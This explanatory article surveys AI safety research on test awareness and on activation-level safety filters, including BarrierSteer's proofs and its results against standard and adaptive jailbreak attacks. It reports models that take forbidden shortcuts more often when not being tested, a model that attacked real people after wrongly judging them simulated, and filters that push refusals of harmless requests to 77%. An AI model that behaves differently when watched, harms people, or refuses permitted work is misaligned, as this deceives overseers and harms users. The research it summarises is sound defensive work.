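In RoboRisk's simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks near people. On the real arm, these two models, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, never completed the tasks of moving a cleaver around a hand or handing over a knife, and in many runs they didn't start. A filter calibrated in the simulation would have learned from actions that the models rarely proposed on the real arm.

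Agents can also recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one.

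An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), points to a more dangerous error. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative. They are compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also reveals what the test measures.

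The opposite mistake occurs too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

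Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning, which could help engineers find the runs that the agent treated as tests. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

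These findings suggest, but do not directly show, that test awareness would invalidate a calibrated safety filter. Suppose a filter misses one in ten forbidden shortcuts. If the agent tries them in 7% of test runs and 34% of real ones, the failure rate is 0.7% in testing and 3.4% in use. The miss rate may also change if the shortcuts in real use look different from those in the tests.

A certificate like Baheri and Wei's avoids this problem because it assumes the worst permitted action at every step. It still depends on how the environment responds. A file system deletes a file the same way in a test as in real use, but an environment that contains other language models, such as the agents that answer an assistant's emails, may respond differently.

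## Can a safe set be defined on a language model's internal activations?

An engineer can define a safe set on a language model's internal activations and steer the model towards it, but the proofs so far cover only the activations, not the text the model writes. In tests, this kind of steering stopped almost all attacks of familiar types but was much less reliable against attacks designed to defeat it.

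### Text generation as a moving vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation, or hidden state. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from 2024, the list has 1,536 numbers. Each new token produces a new activation, so the model traces a path through the space of possible activations as it writes. If a classifier can identify the region of this space associated with harmful text, an engineer can treat that region as the failure set and look for corrections that keep the path out of it. Failure here means harmful text, whereas for the guardrails trained on outcomes it means a bad result in the world.

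The model computes its activations from the context, so they contain no information about the world that the context lacks. But activations are easier to control than text because each has a fixed length and a program can change it by a small amount.

A language model chooses the next token using its current activations and the keys and values, which are numbers that each layer has stored for every earlier token, so a single activation is only part of the model's state. *DNAlign* (2026) defines the state as all the stored keys and values together with the last layer's activation. This state grows with every token. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, consider it impractical for safety analysis and keep only the latest token's activation at layer 20. Two contexts can share that activation but differ in their stored keys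 and values. Such contexts belong to the same fiber, but one may lead to harmless text and the other to harmful text.

### Word filters and polytopes

The first filters of this kind worked on the model's text. In *CBF-LLM* (2024), Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue used a text classifier as a control barrier function and adjusted the probabilities of the next token to keep the text acceptable. This required solving an optimisation problem while the model was writing, which slowed the model down.

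Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, moved the constraint into the activations. Their method, SaP, converts an activation into a list of features z and learns a safe region with flat sides, called a polytope. A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), defines the region as all z that satisfy

φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every k,

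where each vector φₖ and threshold ξₖ describe one side. If an activation falls outside, SaP searches for a nearby one inside and substitutes it. Like the classifier in a simple alarm, the polytope only judges the present activation.

### Forecasting harmful text

Karnik and Bansal look ahead instead. Their failure margin is

l = 0.5 − c(text so far),

where c is the probability that the text is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The value of the activation zₜ is the smallest margin between now and the end of the answer, at step T:

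V(zₜ) = min over τ from t to T of l(z_τ).

V is defined for a model that always picks its most likely token, which removes all randomness. Unlike the safety value function, its formula has no maximum over controls, so a negative V means that the model will write something offensive if nobody intervenes. Steering may still prevent it.

A small network learns V from the model's own answers, using the discounted safety Bellman equation with γ = 0.99. A simpler version labels every token in an answer with the margin of the finished text. At runtime, the filter leaves the activation unchanged if V is above a threshold. Otherwise, it tries random changes within a radius R and applies the one with the highest V.

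As a monitor on Llama-2-7B, the method flagged 98% of offensive answers and 25% of inoffensive ones. About 14% of the model's answers to one set of test prompts were offensive, and at that rate about six in ten alarms would be false. Karnik and Bansal report that the warning came 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, early enough to stop or redirect the answer.

Tests of the steering covered five open models and used only prompts that had led to offensive answers. Steering made 54% to 85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 40% for SaP. The classifier that supplied the margin also scored these results, so the figures measure how often that classifier rated an answer inoffensive. The steered answers also tended to be less related to the prompt. In one example, steering changed a question about how the reader would feel in someone's shoes into one about the shoes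 of a "5000mm snowstorm".

Some corrections may be too large for the value function V to be reliable. For two of the five models, the search radius was greater than the length of the largest activation (100 compared with 80 for Qwen2-1.5B). V's forecast may also be wrong after a small correction, because the correction changes the latest activation but not the stored keys and values of the earlier words. The edited activation then doesn't match its stored context, whereas the network learned V from activations that did.

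### Classifiers as barrier functions

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, treat classifiers as control barrier functions. Their method, BarrierSteer, starts with 320 harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. They run the model on these prompts, and another classifier labels each answer harmful or harmless. Every activation in an answer gets the same label as the answer, which yields about 2.75 million training examples per model.

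The harmless opening words of a harmful answer therefore count as harmful. So the classifiers in a sense predict whether an answer will become harmful, like the simpler version of Karnik and Bansal's value function.

Four networks b₁ to b₄ learn to be non-negative on harmless activations, and at least one of them should be negative on each harmful one. The filter combines them into a single function of the activation h,

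B(h) = −(1/κ) ln( Σ over k of e^(−κbₖ(h)) ),

where κ controls how closely B follows the smallest bₖ. B never exceeds the smallest bₖ, so if B is non-negative, all four networks rate the activation as harmless.

Let v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ be the model's own movement from the previous activation to the new one. If any network gives hₜ a negative value, the filter looks for the movement u closest to v that satisfies

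∇B(hₜ)·u ≥ −αB(hₜ),

and replaces hₜ by hₜ₋₁ + u. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. With a single combined barrier, the optimisation has an exact solution:

u = v + max{0, −αB − ∇B·v} ∇B/‖∇B‖².

The filter thus pushes the activation in the direction that increases B fastest, and only as far as the condition requires. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP's search.

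For example, suppose B has a constant slope of 1 along this direction and falls from 0.2 to −0.4, with α = 0.1. The condition requires B to rise by at least 0.04, so the filter replaces the fall of 0.6 with a rise of 0.04, and B ends at 0.24.

### The theorem, line by line

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition. They conclude that, under their local model of the dynamics, an activation inside the safe set stays there and one outside moves towards it. Each of these results depends on assumptions that matter in practice.

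The correction satisfies the barrier condition because the filter solves for a movement that does. This also requires the slope of B to be nonzero wherever B is negative, which isn't among the theorem's stated assumptions.

The theorem assumes that only the correction moves the activation, so it models the dynamics as ḣ = u, where h is the activation and u is the correction. In reality, later layers turn the corrected activation into a token, and the model then computes the next activation from that token and the stored keys and values. The theorem describes the edit but not the value of the next activation.

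This assumption removes the difficulty that makes safe sets necessary. If a controller can move the state in any direction by any amount, no state makes failure unavoidable, and almost any smooth classifier is a barrier function. For example, a car's distance to a wall would be a barrier function if the driver could choose any speed at any moment. BarrierSteer's training therefore only teaches the networks to classify, with no penalty for violating the barrier condition.

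**An activation in the safe set is not guaranteed to stay there.** The invariance result covers only one step, and its proof assumes that the barrier condition holds throughout that step, although the filter computes the slope of B only once. The published algorithm also makes no correction while all four networks give non-negative values, so the model's next activation can land outside the set.

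**An activation outside the set moves towards it.** Under the theorem, the violation, −B, shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−α) per step. At α = 0.01 that is about 1%, so halving the violation could take 69 steps even if nothing in the model counteracted the corrections. If B in the example above had instead risen from −0.5 to −0.4, the rise of 0.1 would have exceeded the required 0.04, so the filter would have changed nothing and left the activation on the harmful side. Tran and colleagues confirm that one correction may not bring the activation into the safe set.

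### Why invariance doesn't reach the text

Even if all these assumptions held and B never became negative, the text could still be harmful, because B is only a learned estimate of what the text will be like. Tran and colleagues give two reasons why this estimate can't be perfect. Their training data are finite, while the space of possible answers is enormous, and later layers can still produce harmful text from an activation that the classifiers rate as safe. They state that the method has no worst-case guarantee for text.

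The gap resembles the one between a latent state and a physical system. A certificate would need to bound how harmful the text can be for any context that produces a given activation, much as the fiber defect bounds how unsafe a real state can be. Tran and colleagues don't derive such a bound, which would be hard to find because a language model's fibers contain whole contexts and harm has no agreed numerical scale.

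### Standard and adapted attacks

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on four models with 80 harmful requests kept out of training. The standard tests used the same nine kinds of attack as the training data. The adapted attacks, which were not in the training data, optimised their prompts against the defended model while the filter was running. The table shows how often an attack produced a harmful answer.

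| Model | Standard, no filter | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adapted, no filter | Adapted, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The filter's results against standard attacks are impressive, and new requests didn't defeat it. However, these results are weak evidence about new kinds of attack, and the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the answers.

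The adapted attacks are a deliberate distribution shift. The filter protects Llama-2-7B from them almost completely, but protects Gemma-2-9B very little. The 53% attack success rate for Gemma probably overstates the filter's protection, because it averages runs that differed widely (with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points) and comes from the best of seven correction strengths. At the other six, between 64% and 73% of adapted attacks succeeded, so the filter made hardly any difference.

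The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for these results, but the detailed figures show 0.1 for three of the four models, including Gemma. The choice matters most for Ministral-8B, where adapted attacks succeeded 61% of the time at 0.01 and 20% at 0.1.

### What stronger corrections cost

A larger α usually stops more attacks but also disturbs harmless answers. On Qwen2-1.5B, the trade-off is steep:

| Correction strength α | Adapted attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Score on general knowledge | Score on school mathematics |
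|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 56% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% | 7% |

At α = 1 the filter blocks nearly all adapted attacks, but the model also refuses three quarters of harmless requests. The mathematics score halves even at the weakest setting, where the filter barely resists adapted attacks. SaP and two simpler steering methods lower that score by about the same amount.

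Performance can also drop suddenly as the correction strength α increases. On Ministral-8B, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the average mathematics score from 63% to 10%. At α = 1, Gemma-2-9B's mathematics score fell only from 74% to 67%, but 67% of adapted attacks still succeeded. A stronger correction can't help if the attack produces activations that the classifiers wrongly rate as harmless.

Using several classifiers, each for a different harm, works better than using one. In another test on Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud or violence. Without a filter, 22.8% of answers to prompts from all 14 categories were harmful. A single classifier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. Because each harm has its own classifier, an engineer can add one for a newly discovered harm without retraining the language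 model.

### Proofs with better models of the dynamics

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) model the language model's own dynamics in continuous time, instead of assuming that the activation moves only when pushed. They prove that, from suitable starting states, the path keeps a chosen distance from the boundary of the toxic region. They also calculate a limit on disturbances below which the guarantee weakens only gradually. Keeping this distance can protect against small errors in the boundary, but not against a kind of harm that the classifier fails to recognise.

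*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates the layers by linear functions and uses these approximations to plan the corrections. The controller can then account approximately for how later layers change a correction.

A classifier can be a barrier function without its scores being correct. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a barrier function for almost every choice of the language model's weights if the controller can add a single token in front of the prompt. This result concerns only whether the controller can influence the classifier's score.

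### A useful defence and a narrow guarantee

Such filters can be worth using even without a proof about text, because they work on top of a model's existing safety training, add little delay and can block most attacks of known types. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can already use classifiers on activations to detect harmful answers in production, but they don't consider their own steering method ready for production. They tested it only on open models of up to 9 billion parameters, and their results on adapted attacks show that engineers should test each model separately.

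The word "guarantee" has a much narrower meaning, referring to a learned region of activations and a simplified model of how they move. Another survey, *When control meets large language models* (2026), concludes that control of language models with enforceable constraints and verifiable guarantees "remains largely unrealized". It describes one method, LiSeCo, as making provable corrections, but these are proven only to steer activations into regions an engineer defined in advance.

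### Reading activations

Better ways of reading activations might narrow the gap between those regions and the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped find cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Engineers could use such findings to check whether test runs can fairly be used to calibrate a filter. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

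In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such research in production, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
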